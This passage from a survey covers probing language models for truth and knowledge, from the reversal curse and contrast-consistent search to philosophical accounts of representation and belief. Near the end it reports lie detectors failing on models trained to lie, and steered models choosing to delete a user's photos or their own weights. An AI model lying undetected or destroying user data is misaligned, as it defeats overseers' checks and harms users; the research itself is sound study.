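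Left-to-right training is a plausible cause. If a name always comes before its description in the training text, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but never the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80 per cent right on one reversal task where Llama got none right. A modified form of fine-tuning improved Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

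In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text once forwards and once backwards, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks. The researchers argue that more text alone wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in very large collections. The reversal curse therefore seems to be a weakness of a common training method, not of language models in general.

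A model's ability to recall a fact in reverse is harder to measure when the fact is real. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

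The second set of questions included only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, which should, if anything, have made those questions easier. GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower its score. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The figures describe models from 2023, and a newer model could do better simply because its training text states more facts in both orders.

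### Which of BERT's failures persist

Like BERT, larger models have trouble with rare facts, and those trained only from left to right can fail when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact. Larger models can also rely on common answers, as Llama 2's sharp drop on the balanced WIKI-UNI test showed. They have improved more on negation than on these other problems.

Some models are more sensitive to wording than others. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave five small models the same logic questions with different phrasings, answer words and orders of the options. With ordinary answer words such as "yes" and "no", Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy stayed between 87 and 92 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a model of about the same size, had a standard deviation of 10.7 points. These questions test reasoning rather than recall, but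 the results show that a modern model's score can still depend heavily on how a question is asked.

### Looking for truth without labels

A model may also give a false answer for reasons other than ignorance. Training on human writing can teach it to repeat misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward errors that the raters don't notice. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find a model's "latent knowledge" in its hidden states, without using its answers or any human labels.

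Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and take the hidden state at the end of each. The two states differ both because the last word differs and because one version is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No".

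They then train a linear probe that turns each state into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the version is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", training minimises

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises indecision. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

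CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so the score could not fall below 50 per cent. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right an average of 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

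The most interesting test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. We would expect this if the model still encoded the right answers while imitating the wrong ones. But the wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

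### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy Burns and colleagues' consistency condition. Burns and colleagues had assumed that few properties other than truth would satisfy it. For example, suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an odd number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others. The two numbers always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the outputs depend only on the number of words.

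The proof doesn't show that a linear probe will learn such a property, so the researchers also ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They had it process film reviews and used CCS to find out whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Many of the probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

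In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was unrelated to the review. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and ended with "I think it is", so a sensible continuation would agree with her. The probe may have found what the speaker in the text would say. The researchers expect future methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

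The consistency loss may have contributed little to CCS's predictions. A standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" states differ most made similar ones. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

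### Probes that fail on "not"

Labels don't solve the problem by themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe from earlier work that had learned from statements labelled true or false. They trained it on LLaMA 30B's hidden states for statements about topics such as animals and cities, then tested it on scientific facts and on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second attempt, they added the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

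| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18 per cent on the negated facts, since it would be right only where it had been wrong on the original statements. The first set of probes scored between that and chance. CCS was at most 57 per cent accurate on pairs of statements and their negations. In the last layer, its output averaged 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

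An invented example shows how a probe can fail in this way even if the model encodes truth perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the place names belong together and −2 if they don't:

- Paris is in France: (1, 2)
- Paris is in Japan: (−1, −2)
- Paris is not in France: (−1, 2)
- Paris is not in Japan: (1, −2)

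Either number alone is enough to tell which of the first two statements is true. A probe trained to separate them as widely as possible uses both, and its score is the first number plus twice the second. The false negated statement then scores 3 and the true one −3, so the probe mislabels both. If the training data included all four statements, only the first number would separate true from false.

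*Truth is Universal* proposes a similar explanation for the failure on negated statements, in which models represent truth in two dimensions instead of along a single direction. Its classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

### A direction that changes the verdict

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Llama 2 with both statements and their opposites, which generally made the probes work better on new kinds of statement. For the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two topics have nothing obvious in common other than truth.

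The probability of the text doesn't seem to fully explain how probes separate true statements from false ones. When statements are negated, the false ones are often more probable. For example, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements.

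They also tested whether the model uses the direction. Their preferred probe is the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The prompt contained two statements with the labels TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. The researchers added θ to the hidden states at the end of the third statement when it was false. Let d be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. The effect is

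(d after the change − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

If d is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.4 for false ones after the change, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. For true statements, they subtracted θ and calculated the effect in the other direction. These are the results on Spanish words for Llama 2 13B, with probes trained on the locations of cities:

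| Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression (the usual linear probe) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not show that one direction affected the model's verdict much more than the others. It is unclear why a direction trained only on likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. True statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable than false ones, so some of the effect may come from probability.

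The experiments used only simple and uncontroversial statements, so they can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that would pass such a test, including "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Because people have to supply a probe's labels, probes are hardest to train on the disputed questions that would separate these properties. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes of this kind are sensitive to the surrounding text, and that changing the directions they find affects the model's inferences.

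### Detecting a model's own errors

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether an answer that the model had just written was right. They found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to look is "Hartford", whereas earlier studies often used the last token. These are AUROC scores for Mistral 7B Instruct, where 0.5 is chance:

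| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The third row shows that a probe can predict errors fairly well before the model has written anything. Since there is no written answer yet, the probe probably detects how hard the question is for the model. The higher scores at the answer itself suggest that the hidden states there contain something more specific than difficulty.

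The probes carried over only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate encodings of truthfulness rather than a universal one, which conflicts with the broader reading of Marks and Tegmark's results. They also found cases where a probe favoured the correct answer even though the model repeatedly gave a wrong one.

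### Correct answers that a model never writes

Success at detecting errors doesn't establish that a model knows the right answer, since it might encode only that it is unsure. Gekhman and colleagues therefore defined knowledge by how well a model ranks different answers to the same question. For every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, they check whether the correct one has the higher score:

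K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output or from its hidden states. If at least one score from the hidden states gives a higher average K than every score from the output, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model had produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", which the researchers added. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would write them puts "BMW" first and gets three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer is true gets five right, and a linear probe gets all eight. K is therefore 3/8, 5/8 and 1 for the three methods.

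The full study covered about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Another language model judged which were correct. K was higher for the probe than for any output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by 40 per cent on average. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model to check an answer always worked better than using the probability that it would write that answer, so part of the apparent hidden knowledge can be drawn out by asking in a different way.

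In 9 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it. The probe's practical use is limited because it cannot choose a correct answer that was never sampled. Using the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

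An important weakness of the study is that the probe learned from labelled answers to other questions about the same four relations, while the output scores involved no such training. The training data excluded the test facts, but the probe could still have learned what a correct record label or manufacturer usually looks like, much as trained prompts did from LAMA's training facts.

The probe is unlikely to have just learned to prefer probable answers, though. Its training data made that possible, because the correct answers were the model's top answers and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. But such a probe would have given a low rank to an answer that the model never writes.

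### A badly placed threshold

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of such a gap requires access to hidden states. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. But a linear probe, tested on logical structures that were not in its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

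The model's output contains more than its answer, so this is less clearly a case of hidden knowledge than it looks. The model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and answers YES if m, the YES score minus the NO score, is above zero. On its own, m had an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose m is 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions and 2 and 1 for two invalid ones. The model answers YES to all four because every m is above zero, but m ranks both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, and a threshold of 3 would make every answer correct.

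Villuri and colleagues found the best threshold on some logical structures and applied it to others. These are their results for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with the new threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUROC of the YES–NO difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

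Adjusting the threshold corrected most of the smallest model's failure. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because they moved the scores back to the middle of the range. The probe's small remaining advantage shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy closely tracked the scores' distance from the threshold. Much of these models' sensitivity to wording on this task therefore came from a shifted threshold rather than a change in how well they ranked the conclusions.

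Burns and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem. A simple shift to correct for the models' preference for one answer raised their average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent, which removed more than half of CCS's advantage over the uncorrected answers.

A shifted threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results in the same way, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. Gekhman and colleagues also tested facts the model had to recall, whereas Villuri and colleagues supplied everything it needed in the prompt. In both studies, the results show that a probe can outperform the output, but it is unclear how much of that advantage on factual questions would remain if the output scores were used better. Neither study tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

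### Other explanations for a gap

A gap can also come from the answer format. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. When Villuri and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" instead, the 4B model's scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards with one order of the options. The scores contained the information but matched it to the wrong letters, so changing the threshold could not correct the answers.

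In other cases, the probe may succeed without relying on the model's judgement. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the 0.6B model still recognised many invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because they sounded implausible. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion was a sensible sentence made of the same words with the roles swapped, and removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592.

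The problem was worse when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. A classifier using only ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the 4B model's hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without a probe. A study that compared the probe only with chance would have reported that the hidden states reveal the model's errors.

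A probe may also predict what the model is about to answer instead of what is true. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write several lines before answering simple arithmetic questions, and tracked the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as it wrote. On average, the preference for one of them settled 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was visible, and a linear probe could recover that preference from the hidden states.

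In three of the four versions of the task, the model was always right, so those versions could not show whether its early preference tracked the truth or its coming answer. In the fourth, the model was right 84.4 per cent of the time, and the early preference matched the coming answer even when that answer was wrong. A probe tested only on questions that a model answers well can therefore seem to detect truth when it only predicts the model's answer.

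These distinctions matter most for using hidden states to detect when a model is lying. *Did You Lie?* tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they held the opposite of what they stated. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities was much less accurate on the models trained to lie. A detector that performs well on prompted lies may therefore fail on models that learned to lie in training, where people would need it most.

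## What a hidden state must do to count as representation or knowledge, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when words such as "represents", "believes" and "knows" apply to language models. For example, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, and probes and interventions can't by themselves establish that a model believes anything.

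### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. These intents concern something outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, and in their view no amount of it is enough to work out the intents.

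Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

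Today's chatbots would give A sensible advice, so text can teach more useful behaviour than the story suggests. But good advice doesn't prove that a chatbot links words to things, which is what the argument is about. Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from texts labelled with semantic relations, or from program code paired with tests of what the code should output. Developers also train current chatbots on human ratings, and many on images, so the argument applies to them only in part.

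*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) rejects the related argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. The argument confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people form many true beliefs, partly because true beliefs help them reproduce. The paper also cites two replies about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a word's meaning can come from its role among other concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because of how the wider community uses them, just as someone who has never seen a platypus can still talk about platypuses.

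Bender and Koller grant that a model can learn hidden structure, such as syntax, from text alone. They could accept that Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves, keeps a usable record of the board, and still deny that the record is about any discs. Whether matching the board's structure is enough to make the record about the discs is a philosophical question that more probing won't settle.

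### Information, use and error

Harding (2023) avoids this question in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She asks when a model's hidden states represent a property of its input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, for the purposes of a particular task. She proposes three conditions, each with a test:

- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property. A probe should be able to predict it for new inputs.
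- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform the task. If researchers remove the information and leave everything else alone, the output should get worse in the way one would expect.
- **Misrepresentation:** a hidden state can be wrong about the property. If researchers take an input that the model handled badly and correct the hidden state, the output should improve.

In the second test, it is hard to tell when the information is gone, because nobody knows how the later layers extract it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention should raise the uncertainty of every plausible probe for the property and barely affect probes for other properties. For example, if the intervention lowers the probability a probe gives "plural" from 95 to 50 per cent, the probe's uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels.

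The intervention also has to change the output in the right way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention removes only the information about the subject's number, the model should choose each about half the time. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have damaged something else, such as tense.

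Harding illustrates the third condition with a version of BERT that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state to encode "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property, so Harding treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approach to different degrees. Work on removing information from BERT shows how hard these ideals are to meet, since null-space projection can damage properties that researchers didn't intend to change. The early LSTM study came close to passing the third test, because correcting the decoded grammatical number of a subject also corrected the model's choice of verb.

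Some philosophers require only that a representation carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that language models face no special barrier to representing the world by this standard. But a representation should be able to be wrong, and smoke can't misrepresent fire. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's first two and drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The third condition is still useful in practice because it can help distinguish a model's errors from a probe's.

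### Standards for belief

A model could represent whether a subject is plural without believing anything. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a more specific kind of internal representation, one that marks whether a sentence is true and that the model uses to produce its text. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy: the decoded verdicts should be mostly right on subjects where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. This rules out test sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although disputed claims are often the ones people most want to know a model's beliefs about.

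Coherence requires the verdicts on related sentences to be consistent. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but "the number is even" and "the number is odd" should still get opposite verdicts.

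Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and job applicants. The requirement is partly practical, because a model that marked truth differently in every subject would still track the truth in some sense, but people couldn't read its beliefs in a new area. Failure may therefore reflect the limits of current methods more than a lack of beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect the standard to become easier to meet as methods improve.

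The fourth standard is that the model must use the hidden state when it makes choices. Suppose a model picks an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it might pick the newspaper instead. Such tests are harder to design than tests for grammar, because a belief can serve many goals. A true belief can help a model inform people or deceive them.

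### What a correct answer leaves open

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Under most of them, a correct answer to a cloze query is only the beginning:

| Definition | What it requires besides a true statement | What a correct cloze answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The model believes it, believes all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Whether the related beliefs fit |
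| Justified true belief | The model believes it and has a justification, such as a source or a line of reasoning | Where the answer came from |
| Intellectual virtue | The model believes it only because it is aiming at the truth | Whether the answer was a guess |
| Predictive accuracy | The belief leads to correct answers on relevant matters | Whether those answers are correct |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Nothing, if the bank is whatever the model outputs |

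A single correct answer is enough only under the last definition, and only if knowing a fact means no more than stating it. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition that way. They consider most LAMA-based work closest to true belief or predictive accuracy, but note that this work usually doesn't check the related beliefs.

They show that the definitions can disagree about whether a model knows something, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model generated the claims that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also generated the claims that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So the model doesn't know the fact under the first definition. It does under the second, because when asked to explain, it correctly listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals.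 It also does under the fourth, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

The first definition is too strict for people as well, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know. The second is too easy to meet if any sound explanation counts, because a model can write a correct explanation that had no part in producing its answer. Chalmers (2025) gives this warning about written reasoning in general in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

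Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition of knowledge among philosophers; 62 per cent of them agreed with it, as did 57 per cent of computer scientists. It is also one of the hardest to test, because nobody has a settled way to check whether a model aims at the truth. Researchers might, however, learn to tell from a model's internal mechanisms whether it is recalling a fact or guessing.

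When asked whether current language models know anything, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. Of the computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes. Both groups were more open to the idea that language models could know things in theory. The answers are from 2024 and might be different now, but better models alone wouldn't resolve a disagreement about definitions.

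### Knowledge from tasks and knowledge of the world

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, accept that language models have an unusual kind of knowledge, which they call instrumental knowledge. It is the ability to perform tasks across a wide range of subjects. To predict the next word, a language model often has to infer what task a text involves, such as translating or summarising, and it can produce good answers this way without any model of the things described. Worldly knowledge, by contrast, requires using a world model whose structure matches that of real objects and processes.

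They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight of ten times. Someone who imagines the objects would hardly notice the change. A system that compares how plausible the phrases sound could easily go wrong, because people rarely write about balancing spheres on cubes. The example illustrates the distinction well, but two questions reveal little about how GPT-4, a 2023 model, worked, and even less about its successors.

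Yildirim and Paul think the two kinds of knowledge can overlap. A detailed world model takes substantial resources, so training may produce only as much of one as common tasks require. A rough model is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but not to trace its path. They treat Othello-GPT as evidence that predicting the next token can produce a world model, but caution that ordinary text may not offer such favourable conditions. They also mention a study of colours, which people write about constantly. In that study, the similarities between a language model's vectors for colours had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive.

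### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Chalmers argues that finding out which concepts are active in a model isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model's attitude towards what it represents matters too, because a system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has war as a goal. Philosophers call states such as believing or wanting something to be the case propositional attitudes.

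David Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. The log would have to distinguish active judgements, which are in the hidden states and can be studied with probes, from standing beliefs, which are in the weights and can be studied with edits such as ROME's.

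Current probes fall far short of this. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each statement, and to do so they must know when the statement is true. Chalmers sees some progress in a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third matches names to countries, so the method can recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But these probes don't show whether a model has goals, and there is no obvious source of correct labels for training a probe that would.

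To avoid arguments about whether a model has a mind, Chalmers also allows "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat could have them, representing that the room is at 60 degrees and having the goal of 70. Evidence that a model has attitudes in this sense need not show that it is any closer to human belief than a thermostat is.

### Three cases

When BERT completes the query about Jean Marais's native language with "French", its final hidden state carries information about the answer, because BERT computes the answer from that state. But the information could be about Marais himself, his French-sounding name, or the fact that "French" is the most common answer to such queries. To find out which of these BERT uses, researchers would have to change one while holding the others fixed.

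BERT took the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi for an Italian speaker. This is misrepresentation if the hidden state stands for his native language, but the state was correct if it stands for the language his name suggests. E-BERT corrected the answer by using a better vector for Ceccaldi, which resembles Harding's third test. But that vector came from outside BERT and also removed the spelling of his name, so it changed much more than one property. The answer about Marais meets LAMA's definition of knowledge. It fails the virtue definition if BERT guessed from the name, and we can't tell from the answer alone whether it did.

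The board record of Othello-GPT does much better, at least in the version trained on random games. Probes decode nearly every square, and changing a disc in the hidden states changes the predicted moves to fit the new board. After such a change, the record no longer matches the game actually played and the model predicts moves that are illegal in that game, so the record can misrepresent. Harding's own test would go further and repair an error that arose without intervention. The version trained on tournament games would suit this test because it predicts illegal moves more often. Chalmers takes the interventions as a strong case that the model has an attitude whose content is the board.

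The third case is the truth probe that worked on ordinary facts but failed on negated ones. Harding's information condition always applies to a particular set of inputs, and the probe meets it on affirmative sentences but not on a set that includes negations. The probe also violates coherence, because it often labels a sentence and its negation both true or both false.

The probe may have found a property that only correlates with truth in affirmative sentences, so its errors don't show that the model confuses "orbits" with "doesn't orbit". Researchers could test this by correcting the hidden states that the probe reads as wrong and checking whether the model's answers improve. If they don't, the error is probably in the probe.

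| Condition | BERT on Marais | Othello-GPT's board | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, but perhaps only about the name | Yes | Only without negations |
| Use | Unclear which information BERT uses | Yes | Not tested |
| Misrepresentation | Depends on what the state stands for | Yes, after an intervention | Could be the probe's error |
| Coherence | Poor across different wordings | Good for the random-game version | Poor |
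| Knowledge | Only on the weakest definitions | Plausible within the game | Not shown |

### Is "represents" only a useful description?

One can accept all these results and still doubt that anything inside a model is a representation. Harding mentions the possibility that talk of representations is entirely misleading. In that case, we could accurately describe how the model multiplies its vectors and which outputs follow from which inputs, but there would be no level in between at which it works with nouns or board positions.

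A milder view is that people say a system "represents" something because this description helps them predict what the system will do. Chalmers is sympathetic to part of this view. He accepts that an account of the computations alone may predict a model's behaviour better, but such an account can be too complicated for people to follow, and it misses general patterns. Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, defends a more realist position. He argues that many explanations work because systems really have internal states that interact to perform a task and correspond to the world in ways the system can exploit. He acknowledges that philosophers have no strong consensus on what representation is.

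For most experiments, the choice between these views makes little difference. Someone who thinks the board is only a useful description of Othello-GPT's hidden states should still expect the interventions to work, because otherwise the description wouldn't be useful. The choice matters when two descriptions fit equally well, for example if "the board" and "what matters for the next legal moves" predicted the same results. A realist would then want to know which one the model's computations depend on, while someone who cares only about usefulness could keep both.

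Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes all the ways a medium can vary from the format of a system's representations, which includes only the variations to which the system's operations are sensitive. BERT's last layer varies with phrase boundaries, but removing that information doesn't harm the model's predictions. By this standard, a successful probe may reveal something about the medium without showing what the model represents.

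Ruyant makes a different sceptical argument in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* He compares language models to the models that scientists build, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate texts defined by their makers, not the world directly. On this account, a false answer about an actor can still be a faithful example of the kind of text the model represents. But his claim is about the model as a whole, so some of its hidden states could still stand for board positions or plural subjects if the model needs them to produce the right texts.

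The dispute now extends to claims about feelings. Two studies from 2026 decoded pain and emotions from language models' hidden states. Barenholtz repeated the analyses with static word vectors, which separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. The same vectors also worked well for identifying twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them. Hardly anyone would say that a fixed list of word vectors feels pain, so decoding alone is very weak evidence that a language model does.

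The original studies also found effects on behaviour, which Barenholtz's comparison doesn't cover. Changing the pain direction led some models to choose actions that would delete a user's photos or the model's own weights. This is evidence that those models use the direction, which could support the claim that they represent pain. But a doctor can represent a patient's pain and act on it without feeling pain, so even a model that met all of Harding's conditions for representing pain might not be suffering.
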